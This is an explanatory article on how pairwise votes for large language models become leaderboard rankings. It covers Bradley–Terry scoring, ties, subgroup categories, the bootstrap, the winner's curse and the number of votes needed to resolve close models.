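# Stability of subgroup model rankings in small-margin pairwise LLM preference studies

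## How pairwise votes become a ranking, overall and within a subgroup

In a pairwise preference study, people see answers from two large language models (LLMs) to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Analysts turn the votes into a score for each model and rank the models by score. Many studies also publish subgroup rankings, which use only the votes on one type of prompt, such as coding, or from one demographic group, such as an age band or a profession. Subgroup rankings often differ from the overall one. When voters split almost evenly between two strong models, as they often do, the order of the two in a subgroup may depend on which votes happened to come in, and new votes from the same kind of people could reverse it. The difference may therefore not show which model better suits that task or group.

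### From a vote to a win rate

The best-known study of this kind is Chatbot Arena, a public website opened in 2023 by the research group LMSYS and now run by a company called Arena (for a time LMArena). A visitor types any prompt and reads answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one answer, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until one model seems better. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site collects comparisons rather than grades because a large crowd of strangers will not share a grading standard, but each can say which of two answers is better. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ* only votes on anonymous answers count towards the ranking.

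A decisive vote is one that names a winner. A model's win rate against a rival, p, is the share of decisive votes between the two that it wins, and its margin, δ, is p minus 0.5. A model that wins 520 of 1,000 decisive votes has a win rate of 0.52 and a margin of 0.02.

The win rate is enough to rank two models, but not many models, because the votes spread thinly over the pairs. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs, so the average pair had about 200 votes, although the site deliberately collected more votes on closely matched pairs. A ranking needs one score per model, based on the votes from all pairs.

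### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a score, s, and ties the win rate to the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Equal scores give a win rate of 0.5. The difference s_A − s_B is the natural logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The analyst fits the scores by maximum likelihood, choosing the scores that make the observed votes most probable. Only differences enter the formula, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted win rates unchanged, and the analyst has to fix one model's score. Chatbot Arena fixed a version of Mixtral at 1,114, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*.

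With only two models, the formula adds nothing to the win rate. With a third, it can also use indirect comparisons. Suppose A beats C in 60% of decisive votes, C beats B in 45%, and nobody has compared A with B. Multiplying the odds gives 60/40 times 45/55, or about 1.23, which corresponds to a 55% win rate for A over B. If there are also direct votes between A and B, the fit combines them with the indirect ones. When splits are near even, 100 votes between A and C plus 100 between C and B carry about as much information about A versus B as 50 direct votes.

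This is why a model's vote count on the leaderboard can include votes from battles against models no longer listed there. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began showing those votes in its totals in August 2025 because they still reduce the uncertainty in the listed models' scores.

The borrowing assumes that a single number per model accounts for all of its matchups. If C is good at exactly the prompts on which B is poor, votes involving C will push A and B away from the order that voters would give them in a direct comparison. Chiang and colleagues accept that real votes may not follow the logistic curve, so they use "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid when the formula is only an approximation. These correct the estimate of uncertainty, but the scores still can't be relied on to predict every individual matchup.

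Arena also corrects for uneven sampling. Some pairs of models meet far more often than others, so when fitting the scores, Arena weights each vote in inverse proportion to how often its matchup appears. This widens the uncertainty around the scores, especially where there are few votes.

### The 400-point scale

Leaderboards rarely print raw Bradley–Terry scores. They convert them to the scale of Elo ratings, the system that chess federations use, where

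P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and R is the rating. A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The conversion multiplies the score by 400 and adds a constant such as 1,000, provided that the fit used base-10 logarithms; for scores in the natural-logarithm form above, the multiplier is about 174. Neither step affects the ranking.

| Rating gap | Win rate of the higher-rated model |
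|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.514 |
| 20 points | 0.529 |
| 50 points | 0.571 |
| 100 points | 0.640 |
| 200 points | 0.760 |
| 400 points | 0.909 |

Near an even split, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven rating points. Even with a 50-point gap, the lower-rated model wins about 43 of every 100 decisive votes. Smaller gaps are common. *Arena-Rank*, the software that computes LMArena's rankings, has sample output based on about 140,000 votes that LMArena released in July 2025. The fourth- and fifth-placed models in that output, versions of OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, have ratings of 1,079.4 and 1,078.1, which implies a win rate of 0.502 for the higher-rated model.

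LMSYS originally computed Elo ratings, which change after every vote and give recent votes more influence. That suits chess players, whose skill changes over time. Most language models stay fixed after release, so the order of votes should not matter, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced the move to the Bradley–Terry model for that reason. The mean ratings hardly changed, but the estimates became more stable.

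### What to do with ties

The Bradley–Terry formula does not allow for ties. One solution is to drop them and fit only the decisive votes. The other is to count each tie as half a win for each model. LMSYS adopted this method, and studies outside the Arena, such as *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), also use it. Software may implement it by giving every decisive vote a weight of two and entering each tie as one win plus one loss.

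Counting ties as half-wins pulls the win rate towards 0.5. If a share t of all votes are ties, a model's margin over 0.5 shrinks from δ to δ(1 − t), so a model with 60% of the decisive votes and a third of all votes tied drops from 0.60 to about 0.57. This cannot change which of two models leads when they meet directly, but it can change the order among three. Suppose A and B each face C but never each other. A wins 60% of its decisive votes and ties half of its matchups, while B wins 58% and ties 10%. With ties dropped, A ranks above B. With half-wins, A's win rate against C is 0.55 and B's is 0.572, so B ranks above A.

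Which treatment is right depends on what people mean by a tie. Counting a tie as half a win for each model treats it as evidence that the two are equally good, which *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) disputes. A third approach, used in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), extends the formula to model ties explicitly. Analysts must also decide how to code "both are bad" votes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a repackaging of the July 2025 votes, codes a tie as 0.5 but "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss, so anyone who reuses the data has to check the coding before computing a win rate. In 2026 Arena began turning a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons, and it discards those in which the user skips the vote, so the votes from these chats are all decisive.

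### How subgroups are made

To build a category leaderboard, the site labels each prompt, keeps only the votes on prompts with a given label, and recomputes the scores from those votes using the same fit.

Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* describes two ways of labelling. Simple rules cover what a program can detect directly, namely the language of the prompt, the presence of code, and a length above 500 tokens (the word fragments that models process). For vaguer categories, such as creative writing or "hard prompts", a language model checks the prompt against a list of criteria. The creative-writing criteria include originality and imagination, so a request for a thank-you email fails but a request for a sarcastic one passes.

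Category labels contain errors. Arena compared its creative-writing classifier with labels from another language model and found a recall of 96.6% and a precision of 66.7%, so by those labels a third of the prompts it put in the category did not belong there. Misplaced prompts make a category's votes look more like the rest of the votes and can hide a real difference. Category definitions also change. In October 2025 Arena tightened its coding rule and applied it to old votes, which made the category smaller. When Arena (2025) compared candidate labelling models for the July release, one was markedly more selective about what counted as instruction-following. Part of the difference between two versions of a category ranking can therefore come from the labeller.

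Categories also overlap. A request for a proof in the form of a Python program could count as mathematics, coding and a hard prompt at once, and its single vote would then enter three rankings. Those rankings would agree partly because they share votes. Categories also differ widely in size. About a third of Arena's prompts qualify as hard, but only 5.5% meet the stricter test for its expert leaderboard, which launched in November 2025 alongside eight occupational ones. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model is listed once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes. If 5.5% of those were expert votes, a model with 1,000 votes would have about 55, spread over all of its opponents.

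Demographic subgroups divide votes by voter rather than by prompt, so the study needs information about each voter. SEAL Showdown, a ranking that the data-labelling company Scale AI launched in September 2025, separates votes by region, profession and age group, as Bloomberg reported in *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Voters also differ in what they ask. Scale Labs, part of the same company, classed 61.2% of medical professionals' prompts within their own field as high-difficulty, compared with 50.7% for legal professionals. A profession's ranking can therefore differ from the overall one because its members want different answers or because they ask harder questions, and the ranking alone is not enough to separate these causes.

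### Standard errors, confidence intervals and the bootstrap

Every score in these rankings is an estimate from the votes that happened to arrive. The standard error is the typical distance between such an estimate and the value that an unlimited supply of similar votes would give. For a win rate from n independent decisive votes it is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

so four times as many votes halve it. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The 95% describes the method: if many researchers repeated the study with fresh votes and each computed an interval, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. In the Arena-Rank output the o3 model's rating has a standard error of 3.3 points, which gives an interval from 1,072.9 to 1,085.9. GPT-4o's runs from 1,071.3 to 1,084.9, almost the same stretch of the scale. Arena also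 converts such intervals into a "rank spread", the best and worst rank that a model might hold.

The bootstrap estimates a standard error without a formula, by resampling the votes. From 1,000 collected votes, it draws 1,000 at random, putting each vote back before the next draw, so some votes turn up two or three times and others not at all. It computes the scores from this new set, then repeats the procedure many times. The spread of the resulting scores approximates the standard error, and the middle 95% of them gives a confidence interval. Arena used the bootstrap until July 2025, when it switched to a closed-form calculation that gave nearly the same intervals in a fraction of the computing time.

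Both methods measure only the sampling variation in the votes. The interval does not widen when a category is mislabelled or when the voters are unlike the people whose preferences matter.

### Two models in ten categories

Suppose 1,000 decisive votes compare models A and B, with 100 votes in each of ten prompt categories. To keep the arithmetic simple, each vote belongs to exactly one category and there are no other models, so the win rates alone determine the ranking.

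| Category | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's lead in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 39 | +78 |
| 2 | 57 | 43 | +49 |
| 3 | 56 | 44 | +42 |
| 4 | 55 | 45 | +35 |
| 5 | 54 | 46 | +28 |
| 6 | 53 | 47 | +21 |
| 7 | 52 | 48 | +14 |
| 8 | 49 | 51 | −7 |
| 9 | 47 | 53 | −21 |
| 10 | 46 | 54 | −28 |
| All | 530 | 470 | +21 |

A wins 530 votes, a win rate of 0.53. The standard error is 0.016, so even with all the votes pooled, the 95% confidence interval of 0.499 to 0.561 just includes an even split. A leads in seven categories and B leads in three. Those three are reversals, meaning that the two models appear in the opposite order from the overall ranking.

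A leaderboard that published the ten rankings would put B first in categories 8, 9 and 10, and someone whose work fell in category 10 might choose B because of it. Voters in those three categories may really prefer B, or the three reversals may have occurred by chance while voters in all ten categories favoured A by the same 53 to 47.

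## Why close win rates change order when the votes are resampled

Chance alone can easily produce three reversals in ten categories. The probability depends on the margin and the number of votes, and is simple to calculate for two models.

### The chance that the wrong model leads

Suppose A's true win rate over B is 0.5 + δ, with δ above zero, and n people cast independent decisive votes. Near an even split, the standard error of the observed win rate, √(p(1 − p)/n), is about 1/(2√n). B comes out ahead when the observed rate lands more than δ below its true value. Dividing δ by the standard error gives 2δ√n, so

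P(wrong model leads) ≈ Φ(−2δ√n)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution, the bell curve, that lies below x.

| True margin δ | 100 votes | 400 votes | 2,500 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (7 rating points) | 42% | 34% | 16% |
| 0.02 (14 points) | 34% | 21% | 2.3% |
| 0.05 (35 points) | 16% | 2.3% | under 0.001% |

At a margin of 0.01, the less-preferred model leads in about one in six samples of 2,500 votes. In the formula, this error rate depends on the margin δ and the number of votes n only through δ√n, so halving the margin requires four times as many votes for the same reliability.

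Margins are usually larger than this. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) found a median margin of 0.32 among Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. At that margin, even 25 votes would almost always give the right order. But 17.6% of the pairs had margins of 0.10 or less, as did 41% of comparisons on a code-generation platform. Lee adds that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, so a sample of well-voted pairs over-represents them. Neighbours on a leaderboard have the smallest margins, and most readers want to know the order of the top few.

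The formula also assumes that the votes are independent. If one person casts twenty votes, or many votes concern the same prompt, those votes carry less information than the same number of independent votes, so the true error rates are closer to 50% than those in the table.

### Reversals when every category has the same preferences

A subgroup with a tenth of the votes has a standard error about 3.2 (√10) times as large as the full sample's. For Arena's expert prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total, the factor is about 4.3. With a margin of 0.02, a full sample of 2,500 votes gives the wrong order 2.3% of the time, while a subgroup of 250 votes does so 26% of the time, even though its voters have exactly the same preferences.

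The same arithmetic applies to the example of A and B in ten categories. Suppose A's true win rate is 0.53 in every category. In a category with 100 votes, B leads about 24% of the time, and the two tie about 7% of the time. (The formula gives 27% because it in effect counts half of the ties as reversals.) The chance that B leads in none of the ten categories is 0.76^10, or about 6%, so at least one category shows a reversal about 94% of the time. The expected number of reversals is 2.4, and three or more occur in about 45% of samples. The three reversals in the example are therefore an ordinary result even with no heterogeneity between categories.

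With ten times as many votes (1,000 in each category), B would lead any given category in only 2.7% of samples, but the order would still reverse in at least one of the ten categories in nearly a quarter of samples.

Subgroup results in drug trials have the same problem. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* (Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues, 2016) reviews a calculation for trials in which the true benefit is the same for all patients and the overall result is statistically significant. The chance that at least one subgroup shows an effect in the wrong direction is about 12% with six subgroups and about 27% with fifteen. These figures are much lower than the 94% in the A and B example because researchers usually plan a trial so that the expected effect is about three standard errors from zero. A subgroup with a third of the patients then has an expected effect of nearly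 two standard errors. In the A and B example, the overall margin is only 1.9 standard errors, which leaves 0.6 in each category.

A reversal between subgroups can be hard to interpret even in a large trial. Tanniou and colleagues describe a trial of the drug metoprolol in 3,991 patients with heart failure. The hazard ratio for death (the death rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo) was 0.55 outside the United States and 1.05 among US patients. According to the drug's US label, this difference could be real or due to chance.

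### Three reversal probabilities that are easy to confuse

The formula above uses the true margin, but someone reading a leaderboard knows only the observed margin and its standard error. Dividing the observed margin by its standard error gives z, the number of standard errors between the observed win rate and an even split. People then quote three kinds of reversal probability, two of which are equal for a pair of models.

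The observed order is wrong if the trailing model has the higher true win rate. Calculating the probability of this requires an assumption about which margins were plausible before the votes came in. Under a flat prior, which treats all margins as equally plausible, the probability is about Φ(−z), where z is the observed margin divided by its standard error. Llewelyn (2025), in *Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication*, points out that this equals the one-sided p-value. For a margin two standard errors from zero, it is 2.3%.

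The share of bootstrap samples in which the order reverses is also about Φ(−z), because the bootstrap treats the collected votes as the whole population and its win rates scatter around the observed rate. This share estimates how often the order would reverse in repeated sampling if the observed margin were exactly right.

The chance that a fresh sample of the same size reverses the order is higher, because each sample's win rate differs from the true one by an unknown amount. Under a flat prior, the variance of the predicted result is therefore twice that of a single sample. *p-Values for Credibility* (2017), a paper on how far a single study's result deserves belief, derives the probability of a reversal as Φ(−z/√2).

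| Observed votes | z | Order is wrong | Bootstrap samples that reverse it | Fresh sample reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All: A leads 530–470 | 1.9 | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| Category 1: A leads 61–39 | 2.3 | 1% | 1% | 6% |
| Category 7: A leads 52–48 | 0.4 | 34% | 34% | 39% |
| Category 10: B leads 54–46 | 0.8 | 21% | 21% | 29% |

If 3% of bootstrap samples reverse the overall order, the chance that a repeat of the study would reverse it is better estimated at 9% than at 3%. A repeat is less likely to reach statistical significance than to keep the same order. Llewelyn cites the Open Science Collaboration's repeats of 97 studies, where the original p-values averaged 0.028 but only 36% of the repeats were significant at the 0.05 level.

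The flat prior is poorly suited to subgroups. Under it, B's lead in category 10 has only a 21% chance of being wrong, because the calculation leaves out the other nine categories, where A leads by 484 votes to 416. If preferences vary little between categories, the chance is much higher. For example, if A's true win rate is 0.53 in every category, B's lead is certainly wrong, and A would lead in a fresh sample of 100 votes 69% of the time rather than 29%. How much weight to give the other categories depends on how much preferences vary between categories, which can't be estimated from category 10's votes alone.

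All these calculations drop or repeat votes at random. Someone who chose which votes to drop could reverse the order of two models with close win rates by removing far fewer votes than random removal would take.

### From two models to a whole leaderboard

Scores change smoothly as votes come in, but a rank stays the same until two scores cross and then jumps by a whole position. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) fitted scores for five models as linear functions of prompt length. The ranking changes abruptly wherever two of the lines intersect.

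The two OpenAI models in the Arena-Rank sample output were 1.3 points apart, and each rating had a standard error of more than 3 points. If the errors in the two ratings are roughly independent, a new set of votes of the same size would swap their places about 42% of the time. Where models are rated a point apart, one whose rating comes out 3.3 points too high moves up three places, even though 3.3 points corresponds to less than half a percentage point of win rate.

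It helps to know how much two rankings would differ if they contained no information at all. Suppose M models are exactly equal, and two independent samples of voters each produce a ranking. Every order is then equally likely in each sample. The two rankings share a leader with probability 1/M, and on average half of all pairs appear in opposite orders. A given model's two ranks are independent draws from 1 to M, so the average distance between them is

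mean rank shift = (M² − 1)/(3M)

Between two random orders, a model's position differs by an average of 1.6 places for five models, 3.3 for ten, and 16.7 for fifty. So if ten models move by an average of three places between two separate groups of voters, the rankings agree barely more than two random orders would. An average shift of one place does not prove that preferences are stable either, since the ranking may combine a few clearly separated models with a cluster whose order is random.

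A subgroup's votes also count toward the overall ranking, so comparing the two needs a further adjustment. If the models were equally good and the subgroup held a tenth of the votes, the shared votes alone would produce a correlation of about 0.32 between the two sets of scores. This overlap makes the expected shift somewhat smaller than the formula's value and raises the expected agreement with the overall ranking. Comparing the subgroup with everyone outside it removes the overlap.

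### Why bootstrapped ranks look too certain

Bootstrapping measures the uncertainty of a rank by resampling the votes, ranking the models each time, and reporting the range that covers 95% of a model's ranks. This works for models that are far apart, but the range is too narrow for close ones. Collecting more votes does not fix this if the models are tied.

If two models are exactly equal, each leads in half of all fresh samples. But any one sample contains a chance gap of z standard errors, and bootstrap resamples vary around that gap instead of around zero. The model that trails in the sample therefore leads in a share Φ(−z) of resamples, when the correct share is 50%. Because the gap is due to chance, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50%, so in one study out of ten, at least 95% of resamples will favour the same model. More votes shrink the gap and the standard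 error together, so z varies as much as before.

Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved the general result. They also gave an example with five equal competitors, one of which scores one standard error too high by chance while the others score their true values. That competitor's rank averages 3 across fresh samples but 1.95 across bootstrap samples, and the variance of its rank is 1.4 instead of 2. The bootstrap therefore ranks it too high and understates how much its rank varies.

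The error grows with the number of competitors. In *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data*, Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues (2024) simulated surveys in which voters chose among seven equally popular parties. They counted an interval as correct only if it contained every rank that the tied parties could hold. For the parties listed first and last, the nominal 95% intervals were correct in only 67% to 74% of simulated surveys. In simulations with up to fifty equal parties, the success rate approached zero. Two equal competitors are an exception because the interval leaves out a rank only when one of them leads in more than 97.5% of resamples. This happens 5% of the time, which is the error rate a 95% interval should have.

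Scores bootstrapped in the ordinary way do not have this problem, so Arena's earlier use of the bootstrap for ratings was sound. The problem arises because ranks are a discontinuous function of scores, which *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) identifies as the reason simple bootstrap intervals for journal rankings are too narrow. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrapped rank intervals altogether because institutions usually differ by little. Leading language models also usually differ by little.

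One fix is to draw smaller resamples. If each resample has m votes instead of n, the accidental gap is only √(m/n) as large relative to the resampling noise. If one of two equally good models leads by two standard errors, it stays ahead in 98% of full-size resamples but in only 74% of resamples a tenth as large. Hall and Miller used resamples 35.5% of the original size for a ranking of 75 Australian schools by exam results. The rank intervals, which had averaged more than 14 places, became 58% longer. Choosing m is difficult because small resamples also obscure real differences. Valid rank sets avoid this choice because they are built from intervals for the differences between scores.

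### The winner's curse

The model at the top of a ranking is there partly because it is good and partly because random error raised its score. Its score is therefore too high on average, even if every model's score is unbiased before the top one is selected. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) note in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that it affects both the best-performing model and the demographic group that seems to benefit most from a treatment, and that it is worst when there are many close competitors.

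In the A and B example, suppose again that A's true win rate is 0.53 in every category. On average, the highest and lowest of ten independent results lie about 1.54 standard errors above and below the true value, so A's win rate should be about 0.61 in its best category and 0.45 in its worst. The observed extremes are 0.61 and 0.46. The category table would therefore show A leading by 78 points in category 1, although a true win rate of 0.53 corresponds to a 21-point lead.

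The usual confidence interval does not account for this selection. If ten categories are equal, an ordinary 95% interval for the one that came out highest contains the true value only 78% of the time. Overestimation also grows with the standard error. If ten equal models each have a standard error of 3.3 rating points, the leader's rating is about 5 points too high on average. In a subgroup with a tenth of the votes, it is about 16 points too high. When subgroups differ in size, the best and worst results are both most likely to come from the smallest ones.

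The simplest correction is to pick the winner with half of the votes and estimate its score from the other half. This makes the estimate unbiased but leaves less data for choosing the winner. Zrnic and Fithian instead use all the votes and widen the interval. They first compute intervals that hold for all candidates at once, concentrating on those that could plausibly have won, and then report the winner's interval. It is almost the same as the ordinary interval when one candidate is far ahead, and widens as the others get closer.

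Their guarantee holds on average over whichever candidate wins. Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, argue that a statement about a specific winner needs a stronger guarantee, one that holds when counting only the samples in which that candidate won. They achieve this by adding a little randomness to the selection, so that a close runner-up is sometimes chosen. In simulated paired comparisons with close competitors, their intervals were about half as long as those from an older method with the same guarantee.

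These corrections change the estimate of how good the winner is. *Valuing Winners* (2026) treats making that estimate as a separate problem from choosing the winner. Someone choosing among ten equally well-measured models, with no other information, should still pick the one with the highest score, but needs the corrected estimate to decide whether its lead justifies a higher price or the cost of switching.

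## How many votes a subgroup ranking needs

A study can put the right model first without enough votes to show that the order is right. When planning a study, researchers usually aim to resolve the pair, meaning that the confidence interval for the difference between the two models excludes zero. A study's power is the probability that it resolves a pair when the models differ.

### The power formula

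A two-sided test at the 5% level picks a winner when the observed win rate lies more than 1.96 standard errors from 0.5. If the true margin is δ, the observed rate varies around 0.5 + δ with a standard error of about 1/(2√n). For 90% of samples to pass the threshold, the true margin has to exceed it by a further 1.28 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 1.96 + 1.28 standard errors and solving for n gives

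n ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / (4δ²)

where α is the significance level, 1 − β is the power, and z_q is the point below which a share q of the standard normal distribution lies. For a 5% test with 90% power, n ≈ 2.63/δ².

| True margin δ | Rating gap | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 70 points | 196 | 263 |
| 0.05 | 35 points | 785 | 1,051 |
| 0.03 | 21 points | 2,180 | 2,919 |
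| 0.02 | 14 points | 4,906 | 6,567 |
| 0.01 | 7 points | 19,622 | 26,268 |

These counts are decisive votes on one pair of models in one subgroup. Ten subgroups need ten times as many, or about 10,500 votes for a margin of 0.05 and 263,000 for a margin of 0.01. In the example of A and B, where A's true margin was 0.03, each category would need 2,919 votes instead of its 100. With 100 votes, the test would detect A's lead only 9% of the time, and the margin would have to be about 0.16 for the test to detect it 90% of the time.

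Far fewer votes, about 0.41/δ² (164 at a margin of 0.05), are enough for the better model to come out ahead 90% of the time. But a reader who sees only the result can't tell whether the model that came out ahead is the better one.

Published sample-size calculations agree with the formula. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests whether language models favour their own medical answers, calculates that detecting a 65% win rate with 90% power requires about 114 observations, while the formula gives 117.

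### Margins in real comparisons

Lee found that six of 34 well-voted Arena pairs (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. At their median margin of 0.072, a study needs 506 votes. On MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of curated prompts, three of 15 pairs were this close. Their median margin was 0.037, which requires 1,878 votes.

These figures are rough because there are so few close pairs. Lee's bootstrap interval for the 10th percentile of Arena margins runs from 0.057 to 0.186, so the number of votes needed at that percentile could be from about 80 to 800.

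Lee argues that curated prompts make models easier to separate, because the variance of win rates between prompts was about 1.5 times as high on the Arena as on MT-Bench (0.102 against 0.066). But nearly every Arena prompt has only one vote per pair of models, so its win rate is either 0 or 1. The Arena variance therefore includes the randomness of single votes as well as any real differences between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes per prompt, so Lee can estimate the voting noise (0.015) and subtract it. Adding it back raises the MT-Bench variance to 0.081 and reduces the ratio to about 1.3. Lee's quantiles don't show larger margins on MT-Bench either, where the median is 0.285, compared with 0.321 on the Arena. The two sets of pairs differ, so these comparisons don't settle whether curated prompts make models easier to separate.

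### Moving votes between prompts

Lee also asks whether a study could get by with fewer votes if it collected more on some prompt types than on others. Each vote on a prompt type with margin δ provides about 2δ² nats of evidence that the models differ, measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence from a coin toss. If ten types all have a margin of 0.05, 1,000 votes provide about 5 nats however the study divides them.

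Lee proves that when nobody knows which prompt types contain the difference, giving each type votes in proportion to its share of prompts is optimal in the worst case, up to a constant factor. In the worst case, the whole difference lies in the type with the fewest votes relative to its share, and proportional allocation gives every type the same ratio of votes to share.

Reallocating votes can help if only a few types separate the models. Lee's procedure collects a few votes on every type, keeps the types with the largest observed margins, and spends the remaining votes there. In simulations, this raised power when the signal was concentrated in a few types and lowered it when the signal was spread evenly across types. In replays of real votes, it gave no gain on the Arena, where prompts were grouped by language, but raised average power on MT-Bench from 6.7% to 8.1%.

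This result concerns a test of whether two models differ at all. Extra votes in a small subgroup still make that subgroup's own estimate more precise, regardless of where the signal is.

### Planning from a pilot

The formula needs a margin, which nobody knows before the study. Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes and gives an example in which one model wins 56% of 50 votes. With that observed margin of 0.06, the formula requires 731 votes.

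The pilot is too small to support that number. The standard error of a 56% win rate from 50 votes is 0.07, so the 95% interval for the margin runs from −0.08 to 0.20. A margin of 0.20 would require fewer than 70 votes. The interval also contains zero, where no number of votes is enough, and negative margins, where the other model is better. If the true margin were 0.02, which requires 6,567 votes, a 50-vote pilot would still show a win rate of at least 56% about a third of the time.

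Lee reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between the margins from a pair's first 50 votes and its final margins. That correlation covers pairs whose margins vary widely, so it shows that 50 votes are enough to distinguish a lopsided pair from a close one. Distinguishing a margin of 0.02 from one of 0.06 is much harder. Estimating a margin to within 0.02 either way takes about 2,400 votes, which would make the pilot larger than the study it was meant to plan.

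It is safer to decide beforehand what margin would matter to someone choosing between the models, and to plan the number of votes around that. If the budget is fixed, rearranging the formula gives the smallest margin the study could reliably detect, √(2.63/n). Lee recommends publishing this figure alongside the win rates. With 400 votes in a subgroup it is 0.08, so there could still be a gap of more than 50 rating points when the study finds "no significant difference".

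### Detecting a difference between two subgroups

Many readers of subgroup rankings want to know whether two groups have different preferences, which takes more votes than establishing who leads overall. Let d be the difference between A's win rates in two subgroups, each with n votes. The variance of each win rate is about 1/(4n), and the variance of their difference is the sum, 1/(2n). Putting this in place of 1/(4n) in the derivation gives

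n ≈ 5.25/d² in each subgroup

for a 5% test with 90% power. That means 525 votes in each subgroup for a difference of 0.10, about 2,100 for 0.05 and about 13,100 for 0.02. The total over both subgroups is 10.5/d², four times the total needed to detect a single pooled margin of the same size. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) provides a check at 80% power, where the constant is 3.92. Its authors' software asked for 796 observations per group to tell 0.50 from 0.57, and the formula gives 801.

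A true reversal is easier to detect than this suggests, because the two margins have opposite signs. If A leads by 0.03 in one subgroup and trails by 0.03 in the other, d is 0.06, and about 1,460 votes in each subgroup are enough to show that the subgroups differ. Showing that A leads in one and B leads in the other takes 2,919 votes in each.

The subgroup can also be compared with everyone outside it. If the subgroup supplies a tenth of the votes, the other nine tenths add little uncertainty, and the subgroup needs about 2.92/d² votes for a difference of d, or about 1,170 for a difference of 0.05.

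### More than two models

A leaderboard's scores also draw on indirect comparisons. Take M models of nearly equal quality and N decisive votes divided evenly among the M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so that each pair has n = 2N/(M(M − 1)) votes. For A and B, the n direct votes count in full. Each of the other M − 2 models adds an indirect route, with n votes against A and n against B, which together are worth n/2 direct votes. The total is

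n + (M − 2)n/2 = nM/2 = N/(M − 1)

Near an even split, k direct votes estimate the log-odds of a win, and hence the difference between two Bradley–Terry scores, with a variance of 4/k. The variance of a score difference is therefore

4(M − 1)/N

on the log-odds scale, and the number of votes needed for 90% power is 2.63(M − 1)/δ². It grows in proportion to the number of models, although the number of pairs grows with its square.

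| True margin δ | 2 models | 10 models | 28 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 263 | 2,400 | 7,100 |
| 0.05 | 1,051 | 9,500 | 28,400 |
| 0.02 | 6,567 | 59,000 | 177,000 |
| 0.01 | 26,268 | 236,000 | 709,000 |

With 1,000 votes in each subgroup, the standard error of the difference between two of ten models is 33 rating points, so gaps below about 65 points remain unresolved. With 28 models and the same number of votes, the standard error is 57 points and the threshold is about 112 points, equivalent to a win rate of 0.66.

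If all 243,329 votes in the January 2024 Arena data had been decisive and evenly spread over 50 near-equal models, each pair would have had the equivalent of about 5,000 direct votes, enough to detect a margin of 0.023. In a category with 5.5% of the votes, each pair would have had the equivalent of 273 direct votes, enough to detect a margin of 0.10.

These are favourable assumptions. When one model wins 90% of the time, a vote provides only about a third as much information about the score difference as a vote between equally matched models, so votes on mismatched pairs are less useful for distinguishing the top models.

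Large category leaderboards can still have very uncertain rankings. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports rank sets, the ranks that the data do not rule out for each model, for an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard. The top model's rank set ran from 1 to 29, and the rank sets of the top five models contained 27 ranks on average.

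Planners can also simulate the whole study and count how often it recovers the right ranking. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) simulated 24 systems with 30 comparisons per participant, and found that 80 participants, or 2,400 votes, would recover the ranking at least 90% of the time. That result depends on how far apart the simulated systems are. Among 24 near-equal systems, 2,400 votes give each pair the equivalent of only 104 direct votes.

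### Ties and repeat voters

These numbers are for independent, decisive votes, and a study usually has fewer of those than total votes. Ties are most common in pairs with small margins, which also need the most votes. The median tie rate was 11.4% among Lee's well-sampled Arena pairs, but 21.1% among those with margins of 0.10 or less. At that higher rate, collecting 6,567 decisive votes requires about 8,300 votes in total.

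Counting ties as half-wins requires the same total number of votes as dropping them, because it shrinks the margin and the variance of each vote by the same factor. Putting the smaller margin into 2.63/δ² overstates the number needed, because that formula uses the variance of decisive votes.

Repeat voting can cost more, because one person's votes tend to favour the same kind of answer. Survey statisticians measure the loss by the design effect:

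design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of votes per person and ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person. Dividing the number of votes by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

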